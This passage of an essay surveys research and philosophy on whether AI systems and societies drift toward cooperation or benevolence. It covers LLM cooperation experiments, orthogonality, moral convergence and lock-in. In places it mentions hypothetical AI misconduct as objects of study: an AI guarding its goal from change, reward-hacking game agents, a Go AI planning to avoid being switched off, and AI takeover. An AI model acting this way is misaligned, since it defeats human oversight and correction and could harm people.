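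When matches had a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each move, the more advanced models from Google and OpenAI cooperated 77% to 88% of the time. With a 75% chance of ending, δ is only 0.25, and cooperation fell sharply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2% of the time and grew from 2 players to 16, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and had been eliminated by the third of five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the direction of the results matches the theory.

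Starting conditions and mistakes also affect the outcome. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked large language models (LLMs) to write complete strategies for the game, telling them to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. These strategies competed in a population of 12, in which high scorers were more likely to be copied, until only one attitude remained. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and three styles of instruction, running each of the twelve combinations 500 times.

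From an equal start, the aggressive attitude took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the combination. Chance alone would give 33%, so selection worked against aggression. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, aggression took over in 12% to 65% of runs, still below the 67% expected by chance. But when each move also had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake, it took over in 52% to 77% of runs and beat chance in three combinations. Players whose strategies depend on retaliation can punish a mistake as if it were deliberate, and two such players may go on punishing each other. Cooperation lost most of its advantage at this error rate, which may or may not be realistic for dealings between AIs.

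These games have only two players, so each knows whom to punish. The outcome is worse in large anonymous groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose an AI model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy others who earned more. In one of the games, a public goods game, players either keep a point or put it into a fund that is doubled and shared equally. A contributor gets back half a point for each point contributed in a group of four, but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64.

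The table gives the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is scaled so that 0% is the worst possible total for the group and 100% is the best.

| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
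| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think small groups do better because some of them happen to contain only public-spirited users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half of all users are public-spirited, about one in 16 groups of four contains only such users, but a group of 64 almost never does. Willis and colleagues present the results as a map of attractors and make no claim about how long a real population would take to reach one. If users reconsidered their choice once a month, 2,000 generations would last 167 years, although the populations may have settled well before the end.

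The anonymity matters because it removes the reputation that Millidge's argument requires. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested arrangements that might make up for its absence. Six recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas. The researchers then let them play repeatedly, see one another's records, hand their decisions to a trusted mediator, or sign contracts. Contracts and mediators worked best, while repetition became much less effective when partners varied. When the researchers simulated selection for high individual payoffs, cooperation under these arrangements increased.

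A contract can make cooperation the better choice even for purely selfish players. *CoopEval* uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector must give the other player 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. This is the best experimental support for the hopeful view, but it depends on someone being able to enforce the transfer, and an AI stronger than everyone else could refuse to make it.

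### Separating selection from other causes

A rise in cooperation over several generations doesn't prove that selection caused it. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents donate resources to one another, and each donation doubled in value for the recipient. The richer half survived each generation, and newcomers wrote their own strategies after seeing the survivors'. Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. But the new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had seen. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the way Claude rewrites strategies rather than from generous agents doing better.

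Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, dealt with this problem by adding a control group. Their 20 agents solved arithmetic problems, and when an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced its own. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When the researchers removed and copied agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This second rise could be due to chance, but researchers without a control group might have credited all of it to selection.

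In a market that charged for the length of answers, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although nobody had put a price on mistakes, because agents that wrote less also got more sums wrong. If customers paid for cheap, quick answers, AIs might similarly become more or less cooperative without anyone having asked for either change.

The behaviour of today's models is also not a reliable guide to what selection would favour. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five language models became more cooperative on average as the stakes rose, while a simulated population under selection moved towards defection. The comparison is only descriptive, because the models had fixed habits from training and the simulated population did not. Still, it suggests that cooperative habits from training could disappear once AIs have to compete for survival.

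### Patience and wealth

The patience argument doesn't depend on cooperation. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that, in the long run, the most patient households would own all the capital in an economy. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for a model in which households can't borrow. The model approaches its only steady state from any starting point, and the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, which could be ten years or ten thousand.

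Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano have applied similar reasoning to values. Hanson expects that competition will eventually favour people and organisations that take a long view. Christiano has suggested that this could help altruists, since someone who wants to benefit people in the far future has a good reason to save.

Selection for patience might take decades or centuries, depending on how much spending rates differ. Suppose everyone earns the same return on their wealth, but patient people spend 1% of their wealth each year and others spend 2%. The patient people's wealth then grows faster by one percentage point a year, whatever the return is. This is the two-type model of selection again, with s = 0.01, so patient people who start with 1% of all wealth would take about 460 years to reach half. With a gap of twenty percentage points a year, they would take about 23 years.

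With a gap of twenty points a year, it would take about 23 years.

Saving alone can't easily produce such a large gap. If other people spend everything their capital earns but none of the capital itself, the gap can't be larger than the rate of return. At a 5% return, the gap is at most five points, and reaching half takes about 92 years. A twenty-point gap would need returns of at least 20% a year, or rivals who were spending down their capital. Advanced AI might raise returns that far, but people earning 20% a year on their wealth might also start to save most of those earnings. Patient owners also have to invest well, because a careful saver who invests badly can fall behind someone who spends more but invests better.

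The patience also has to last, and 460 years is about 18 human generations. A single extravagant heir could end the process. Foundations or AIs might keep the same aims for longer. Governments can also change the endpoint. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can lead to a steady state in which less patient people also own some capital.

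Selection for patience would raise agents' δ, which supports cooperation. But an agent that discounts the future by 5% a year and meets its partner annually already has a δ of about 0.95, far above the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.67. Greater patience would also do little about the main causes of failed cooperation in the experiments, which were that partners were unlikely to meet again, made mistakes or couldn't identify cheats.

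### Patient for what, and in time for what?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to the patience argument that patience can serve any goal. Someone might save for a thousand years in order to help strangers, to live in luxury afterwards or to fill galaxies with shrines to themselves. An agent that values only growth would save as much as the most devoted altruist. Altruists may be more patient than average, which would give them some advantage over people who discount the future, but not over patient people with other aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that patient people might be wrong about morality, and that it might even be right to discount the future.

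Their other reply is that the major decisions may come too soon. Suppose that within twenty years people settle who controls most of the world's resources, and the settlement lasts. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, they would have only 1.2% by then. With a twenty-point advantage they would have about 36%, enough for a strong negotiating position but not a majority.

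MacAskill and Moorhouse note that trade might speed up this process. A person who discounts the future at 5% a year values a dollar in a hundred years' time at less than one cent today, so patient people could buy claims on the distant future very cheaply, without first outgrowing everyone else. They would need sellers who already owned something in that future, and courts or other institutions that would still honour the contracts a century later.

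## The view that rational reflection leads to benevolence

The patience argument can't show that patient owners would use their wealth well, because saving for a thousand years doesn't teach anyone what is worth buying. Some writers think that an agent that reasons well enough for long enough will work out what is good and want to bring it about, whatever it wanted at the start. If they are right, a superintelligence would correct any mistakes its designers had made about its goals.

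The strongest form of the argument has three premises. The first is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The second is that people can come to know such truths, so an agent far more intelligent than people would know them too. The third is moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If cruelty to animals is wrong, then on these premises a superintelligence would discover that it is wrong and so be motivated to prevent it.

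In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Dung explains that the mathematician Olle Häggström set out this version. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. About 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

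The philosopher Peter Railton gives a more empirical reason to connect intelligence with morality. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as a sign of this. If so, a system that learned enough to become superintelligent would learn morality by default, though not necessarily. According to Dung, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. But those scientists had human feelings and upbringings, so their example can't show what intelligence would do without either.

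In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers framed the question as a dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume's view implies that a system could have any values, however rational it is, while Kant's implies that a fully rational agent is also fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a morality explosion. Chalmers had several doubts about this. Greater intelligence might not bring greater rationality, or Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Values could also depend on intelligence without becoming more moral as intelligence increases.

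Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain, because it isn't obvious that every AI would keep its values separate from its reasoning, or that people do. He also noted that if Kant was right, more intelligent systems could reject their predecessors' values as irrational, so people couldn't rely on good values built into an early system to last.

### Working out what a goal means

Petersen's argument for an ethical superintelligence, which doesn't assume that moral truths exist, starts from a puzzle about how an agent could learn final goals, the goals it pursues for their own sake. An AI that makes paperclips can learn that mining ore is useful by checking whether mining leads to more paperclips. It seems unable to learn a final goal this way, because any standard it used to check the goal would be its real final goal.

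Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, which is too formal to count as a goal itself. An AI told to maximise paperclips has to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips with no paper left to hold. It can look for answers that fit best with one another and with what it knows about the world. People seem to do this too. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, he may have changed his final goal or found a better account of the happiness he always wanted, and there is no sharp line between the two.

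Plans also have to be coherent over time. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his pains and pleasures, except for any that will happen on a future Tuesday. Another philosopher, Sharon Street, calls her version of him Hortense. Hortense books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to stop herself in advance, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, and for software that can copy itself, this gradually becomes cooperation with others.

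He then applies the same reasoning to the past. The AI's designers gave it its goal, so their reasons help settle what the goal means, and they presumably wanted clips that people could use. Even if a designer were a mad scientist taking revenge on a former boss at an office supply shop, that scientist's goals would also have developed from other people's. The AI would see no sharp line between them, and so would come to look for coherence among everyone's goals.

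This backward step is the weakest part of the argument. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that led their ancestors to have children, and many use contraception anyway. An agent can understand exactly where a goal came from without adopting the aims of whatever produced it. Petersen admits that his claims are much less likely to be true together than separately. He lists six, and if each had an 82% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 30%, the figure he gives.

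### Intelligence without good goals

The main alternative is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defines it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use that skill to pursue a goal such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions, such as an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

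The thesis doesn't require Hume's view. Bostrom points out that an agent might be superb at planning but lack the ability to grasp moral facts fully. It might also grasp them and be somewhat motivated by them, but have a stronger desire for something else.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly criticizes writers for often jumping from that to a claim about what is likely. The thesis is enough to refute the view that every superintelligence must be good, but a forecast also requires evidence about which goals developers' methods tend to produce.

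Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence like a person's. To keep a foolish goal forever, it would need to have only instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given end and never questions the end. They imagine a superintelligent player of the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could think "I cannot win if someone turns me off" and plan to rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its thinking arbitrary. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point is for both to enjoy it, and may let the child win.

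They claim only that the standard argument for catastrophe is unsound, not that a superintelligence would be benevolent. They accept that narrower AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

Dung replies that being able to question a goal is different from having a motive to change it. An AI might write the best ethics papers in the world and still care only about paperclips, in which case it would have the reason Omohundro described to protect that goal. Bostrom describes exceptions in which an agent would change its goals. It might already want to become compassionate, or it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.

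People sometimes change their final goals, which is a problem for Dung's reply. He suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as the drive to eat, which nobody revises. That is doubtful, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. His better answer is that AIs may differ from people in this respect. Many current systems learn by trying to increase a reward, and developers can specify almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have found ways to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing the game as intended, and they didn't stop pursuing points as they became more skilful. Dung leaves open whether training on any reward at all could produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

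Dung also thinks that internalism is less reassuring than it seems. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel any motivation to follow it. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor is only using moral words, without making sincere moral judgements. They would say the same of an AI that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. The three-premise argument therefore works only if high intelligence guarantees sincere moral judgement, and internalism by itself doesn't show that.

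### A coherent Caligula

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended the Kantian idea that acting on a fully consistent policy makes a person moral. In reply, Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who is perfectly coherent and wants to maximise suffering. Sharon Street took up this character in a 2009 defence of "ideally coherent eccentrics". Her Caligula has made no mistake of fact or logic. On her view, an agent's reasons depend on what the agent values, so more reflection would give him no reason to stop.

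Hortense is under pressure to change when she thinks her plans through, because they conflict with one another. Caligula's plans have no such conflict, so reflection doesn't change him. If such an agent is possible, reflection has more than one attractor, and an agent's starting values help determine which one it reaches.

Street also describes a coherent version of Tuesday indifference, in which a creature still feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it. Petersen agrees that this creature could be coherent, because it always avoids the distress that pain normally causes. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that cases in which preferences change at midnight introduce other complications, which make them a poor test of whether indifference to a future pain is itself irrational.

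A realist can say that Caligula has missed the fact that suffering is bad. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues from moral realism, which it gives about an 85% chance of being true. It also gives a 50% chance of success to a wager that if realism is false, nothing matters, so a disaster wouldn't be bad. Together these leave a 7.5% chance that realism is false and the wager fails. But the wager concerns only whether a disaster would matter, so it can't make a benevolent AI any more likely.

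According to a published summary, *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman 2010) considers three other ways intelligence might lead to good behaviour. An AI might treat people well because it gains from doing so, because it has a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it comes to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman judged these routes insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately prepared for them. The first also lasts only while people have something to offer, a weakness it shares with cooperation among AIs.

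An AI that found the moral truth might still not be good for people. A 2015 essay on the Oxford University Press blog warns that a superintelligence designed to be friendly could discover that humans don't matter and reluctantly set them aside. Trusting the AI's moral reasoning would mean accepting this result, and someone who wants humanity to survive would want a safeguard against it. "Benevolence" covers both the hope that an AI will do what is right and the hope that it will be good for people, but the realist argument supports only the first.

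### Agreement among humans

Humans start with much more in common with each other than with paperclip makers, so they might agree after reflection even if most possible minds would not. This weaker idea appears in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what a superintelligence should do. Yudkowsky says that at sixteen he made a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality and thought that a powerful enough self-improving system would be friendly without further work. The proposal came out of his efforts to correct that mistake.

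In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should work out what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky's AI would do this for all of humanity, working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

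The proposal includes three measures of how badly this could go. Spread is how unpredictable a person's later wishes are, muddle is how much they contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. If humanity's wishes turned out too chaotic, the AI should stop and report failure instead of guessing. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single unifying moral theory for everyone to discover. He also said that different reasonable definitions of a person's extrapolated wishes might lead to different self-consistent endpoints.

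Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says that nearly all humans might want to avoid being turned into paperclips. People can agree on this more easily than on what to do with a galaxy, because that outcome would be a disaster under many different values.

One supporter of a broader convergence argues that it would be odd for reflection to unite only humans. If thinking about morality tends to bring together people with different upbringings, it might do the same for some alien minds, particularly social ones that evolved. The supporter puts the chance of such convergence at about 75%, but gives a good reason for caution. A society that valued paperclips and one that valued staples might both develop rules against theft, because theft gets in the way of making either, and still disagree completely about what to make.

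### Widespread, accurate and motivating

MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose Forethought essay also discusses the patience argument, say that to produce a future close to the best one possible, moral convergence would have to be widespread, so that most people with power shared it; accurate, so that they agreed on the correct moral view; and motivating, so that they acted on it. Someone who gives to the poor, and would keep doing so after learning that another cause did more good, doesn't have the right kind of motivation.

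A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a world dictator would probably reach a near-best future, by finding out what was good and then wanting it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely. They argued in an earlier essay that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, so a small moral error could lose most of it. Readers who think many different futures would be almost equally good have less reason to worry about such errors.

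Today's moral agreement is weak evidence that people will come to agree exactly on what matters. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. With much better technology, the first might want to create minds in uniform bliss, while the second would see little value in minds with hardly any desires.

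People also conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Past moral progress looks like more promising evidence, since many societies have moved towards democracy and equal rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people with modern values will see history as progress towards those values. The trend might also have causes that won't last, such as the economic success of liberal societies while human labour was still valuable. And oppressed groups won many of their rights by protesting and going on strike, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed to enjoy servitude wouldn't do.

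### The dilemma over moral truth

The central argument against expecting reflection to lead to benevolence is a dilemma between realism and antirealism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what people think. If realism is true, people who reflect are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs. But nothing guarantees that the truth is close to what people already want, and most of them might find it alien. If moral beliefs motivate people automatically, as internalists think, people may avoid learning a truth that would make them give up things they enjoy. Otherwise, they may accept the truth without acting on it. Many people already react in one of these ways to the claim that they should give much more to charity.

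According to one version of moral realism, goodness is a property of certain experiences, and anyone who has such an experience notices that it is good. If this were true, reflection could lead to benevolence more easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this view but aren't confident in it. The best experiences might also be ones that no human could have while remaining human, and an AI that had no experiences would never get this evidence of what is good.

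If antirealism is true, the gap between morality and motivation shrinks, because what is right depends on what people would want after ideal reflection. It is then hard to explain why different people would want the same thing. There might be one correct way to reflect, but someone who doubts that there are objective moral truths has little reason to believe in an objectively correct method of reflection. If people choose their own methods, they have to decide how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to favour simple theories, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views.

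MacAskill and Moorhouse call such unsettled choices free parameters. Two people who become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. Other people have to decide whether anything besides welfare matters, and at what rate to trade one good against another. If two people have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of 50 such questions, they have about a 0.5% chance of agreeing on all of them. The answers might not be independent, since one good theory could settle many questions together, but an antirealist needs a reason to expect everyone to find the same theory.

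### Views that drift apart

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction are still near each other, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. If their directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could diverge with more reflection even though they are fairly similar now.

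The random-walk picture assumes that nothing pulls people's views together. Suppose two people's views on some question start at zero and each randomly moves up or down by one unit at every step of reflection. The typical gap between them is about 14 units after 100 steps and 1,400 after a million. If each view also moves 1% of the way back towards a shared answer at every step, the typical gap levels off at about 10 units. The random walk therefore describes what happens without such a pull, but it isn't evidence of whether the pull exists. The realist expects a pull towards the truth, while the antirealist has to find another source for it, such as human nature.

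### Earlier arguments from the limit of inquiry

Philosophers made arguments about where unlimited reflection would lead long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1878 Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He assumed that inquiry would continue for as long as necessary and that a real world, independent of anyone's opinion, would lead investigators towards the same answer. He accepted that human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely, or even cause everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasted.

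Hans Reichenbach used a limit to defend induction, the practice of inferring what will happen from what has happened. Suppose someone wants to know how often a coin lands heads in the long run. Reichenbach's rule is to estimate that frequency by the proportion of heads so far. If the proportion approaches a limit, the estimate will eventually come as close to that limit as anyone likes and stay at least that close.

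But many bad rules have the same property. For example, one could guess 90% for the first million flips, whatever happens, and then follow Reichenbach's rule. Reichenbach knew of such rivals and preferred his own rule for its simplicity. But simplicity is a separate reason from success in the limit, which gives no guidance about what to believe after any particular number of flips.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more exact result in 1962 about Bayesians, who start with probabilities and update them on evidence. If two Bayesians agree about which events have probability zero and see the same evidence, each is certain that their forecasts of the future will eventually become arbitrarily close. This is called merging of opinion.

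In the table, four people forecast the next flip of a coin that lands heads half the time. Ann begins with an open mind. Bob expects 99% heads, as confidently as if he had already seen 100 flips. Cara expects the same, as confidently as if she had seen 100,000. Dan is certain that the chance of heads is 99%.

| | At the start | After 100 flips | After 10,000 flips | After 10 million flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
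| Ann | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bob | 99% | 75% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Cara | 99% | 99% | 94.5% | 50.5% |
| Dan | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The theorem covers Ann, Bob and Cara, but not Dan, who has ruled out the truth in advance. It also puts no limit on how long it takes to reach the truth. Cara meets all its conditions and is still badly wrong after 10,000 flips, and someone stubborn enough could still be wrong after any given number of flips. The philosopher John Earman made this complaint in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), stressing how little we can learn from such theorems about the short and medium run.

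Moral convergence would require more than any of these results provides. The coin gives everyone the same evidence, but it's unclear what would serve as shared evidence in a dispute about whether pleasure or wisdom matters more. The theorem also concerns only beliefs, so Ann and Bob can fully agree about the coin even if Ann is betting to feed her children and Bob to fund a war.

### Whether faster thinking solves the timing problem

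If reflection takes a million years, an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person could finish in one year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, from different starting points. This would remove much of the timing problem where progress depends on thought alone, as when someone looks for contradictions in a moral theory. It would also settle many arguments that are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

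Thinking faster doesn't make evidence arrive faster. If someone flips Cara's coin once a minute, 10 million flips take 19 years, however quickly she updates her beliefs. Some moral questions may be like this, because people learn what a new way of life is like partly by living it. A simulation can replace that experience only if it is accurate enough.

Speed also has no effect on where reflection leads. In the walk without a shared attractor, a faster pair of walkers drifts apart sooner. Nobody knows how many steps moral reflection takes to converge, if it converges, so a millionfold increase in steps per year isn't enough to predict a date for convergence.

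### What language models show so far

Experiments with language models offer some early evidence. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, including Hendrycks, asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes and inferred the values that best explained their choices. More capable models had preferences that were more consistent and more similar to one another's.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this apparent convergence may come from training on much the same data. If so, the models agree because they had similar starting points, and their agreement doesn't show that different starting points lead to the same values. The models also shared some values that few people would endorse, such as valuing human lives differently in different countries. The study compared more and less capable models, but didn't test what happens when one model reflects for longer.

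Anthropic came closer to testing prolonged reflection when it let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other freely. According to its May 2025 report on the model, nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness, and after 30 turns most had moved on to cosmic unity, gratitude and spiritual language, sometimes ending in near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it hadn't trained the model to do it. The conversations show that a model's talk can settle into a pattern nobody planned. But both speakers were copies of one model, and warm words at the end of a conversation aren't evidence that the model would act differently afterwards.

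In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reasoning models often failed to sustain contributions to a common fund, which is evidence against the idea that more thought automatically makes a model kinder. But those models were reasoning about how to play a game, not about what they ought to value. A more direct test would be to train copies of a model to have clearly different values, let them reflect separately for a long time, and then check whether their choices had become more similar.

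### Whether people in power would act on the results

Even if AI advisers agreed about what is good, people with power might not listen to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after thousands of years of reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead. An AI could try to explain its reasoning, but an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

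Wealth might make people more willing to act benevolently. Most people's wants for themselves are easier to satisfy than their wish to help others, so someone who became a million times richer might give nearly all the extra money away. The evidence so far is weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Advanced technology may also create selfish wants that never run out, such as wanting to live for another thousand years or to own more galaxies than a rival.

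For these reasons MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade than in general agreement. If only a minority finds the right moral view and cares about it, it might still bargain for much of what it wants. For example, people with ordinary tastes could keep the Milky Way, while those who want to create as much happiness as possible settle other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it cared about.

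Such bargains are harder when both sides want as many resources as they can get for incompatible purposes. They also create a risk of threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture large numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. People with the right moral view may be less willing than others to make threats. Trade can't help if a small group holds power and nobody in it has the right view, or if early decisions have already ruled out the best futures.

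MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

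## The view that the transition fixes the outcome first

Moral bargains can improve the future only while people still have something to bargain over. Selection, saving and reflection also take time, and some writers expect events during the AI transition to settle the most important questions before these processes have much effect. These writers have to answer a common doubt about whether anything people do now can still matter in a million years.

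### Whether the effects of present actions last

According to the wash-out objection, nobody can predictably improve the very distant future. The next government might repeal a reform, or the reform might have large effects a thousand years later that nobody today could foresee. The philosopher David Thorstad treats these as separate problems in *The scope of longtermism*. According to a summary by Riley Harris, Thorstad calls it "rapid diminution" when effects don't last, and "washing out" when they last but nobody can predict them.

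The philosopher Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that a change makes a lasting difference only if the new state persists and the old one would have persisted without the change. Suppose campaigners turn a dictatorship into a democracy. Their success stops mattering if the democracy later collapses, or if the dictatorship would soon have fallen without them. If democracies collapse at a rate of *a* per year and dictatorships become democracies at a rate of *b*, then after *t* years the campaign's effect on the probability of democracy is e^(−(a+b)t) of its original size. With both rates at 0.5% a year, 37% of the effect remains after a century and about 0.005% after a thousand years.

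Extinction looks like an exception to the wash-out objection, since nothing is likely to bring humans back. People who accept the objection therefore often conclude that preventing extinction is the only reliable way to help the distant future.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) answers that extinction is less special than this suggests. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were exactly 50%, human extinction would have a 25% chance of leaving the region empty. A sceptic who can't say whether the replacements would be better or worse than human civilisation might treat them as equally good on average. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75%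 less than it first seemed.

The same scepticism undercuts the usual long-term concern about AI takeover. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Calling that a long-term loss requires judging that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason why people could make that judgement but could not judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China.

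A sceptic can still oppose an AI takeover because it might kill billions of people alive now. A sceptic might also say that human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble AI futures, which would make a takeover easier to judge. MacAskill replies that human futures also vary dramatically in value. This doesn't prove that anyone can tell in advance which human futures are better. But a sceptic who says nobody can, and still counts AI takeover as a long-term disaster, has to explain why we can judge the long-term value of a takeover but not of different human futures.

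A full answer to the objection has to identify events that could easily have gone otherwise, and whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and change how good we should expect the distant future to be. MacAskill thinks the AI transition could contain several such events.

### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as a reduction in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Before a lock-in event, this uncertainty is notable. Afterwards, a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial probability. Suppose ten ideologies each have a 10% chance of governing most of the future. If a war leaves one of them with a 70% chance, two with 15% each and the others with almost none, the war was a lock-in event, even though nobody yet knows which ideology will prevail.

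The transition can shape the long-run outcome even if society keeps changing afterwards. MacAskill gives the example of one country becoming dominant after the arrival of superintelligence. Its system of government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but the long-run future could still depend heavily on which country had become dominant.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as making key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that definition because it depends on who is able to make the change. For example, a dictator may be able to free the population tomorrow but be certain never to do it. They acknowledge a drawback of their own definition, which puts a rash decision to fix today's best guess in the same category as a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already heard most of the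 arguments.

Lock-in is also not sharply distinct from ordinary path dependence, in which an outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone differently. MacAskill treats lock-in as just a large amount of predictable path dependence.

### How an institution could keep its values

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve many different sets of values for a very long time. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume superintelligence.

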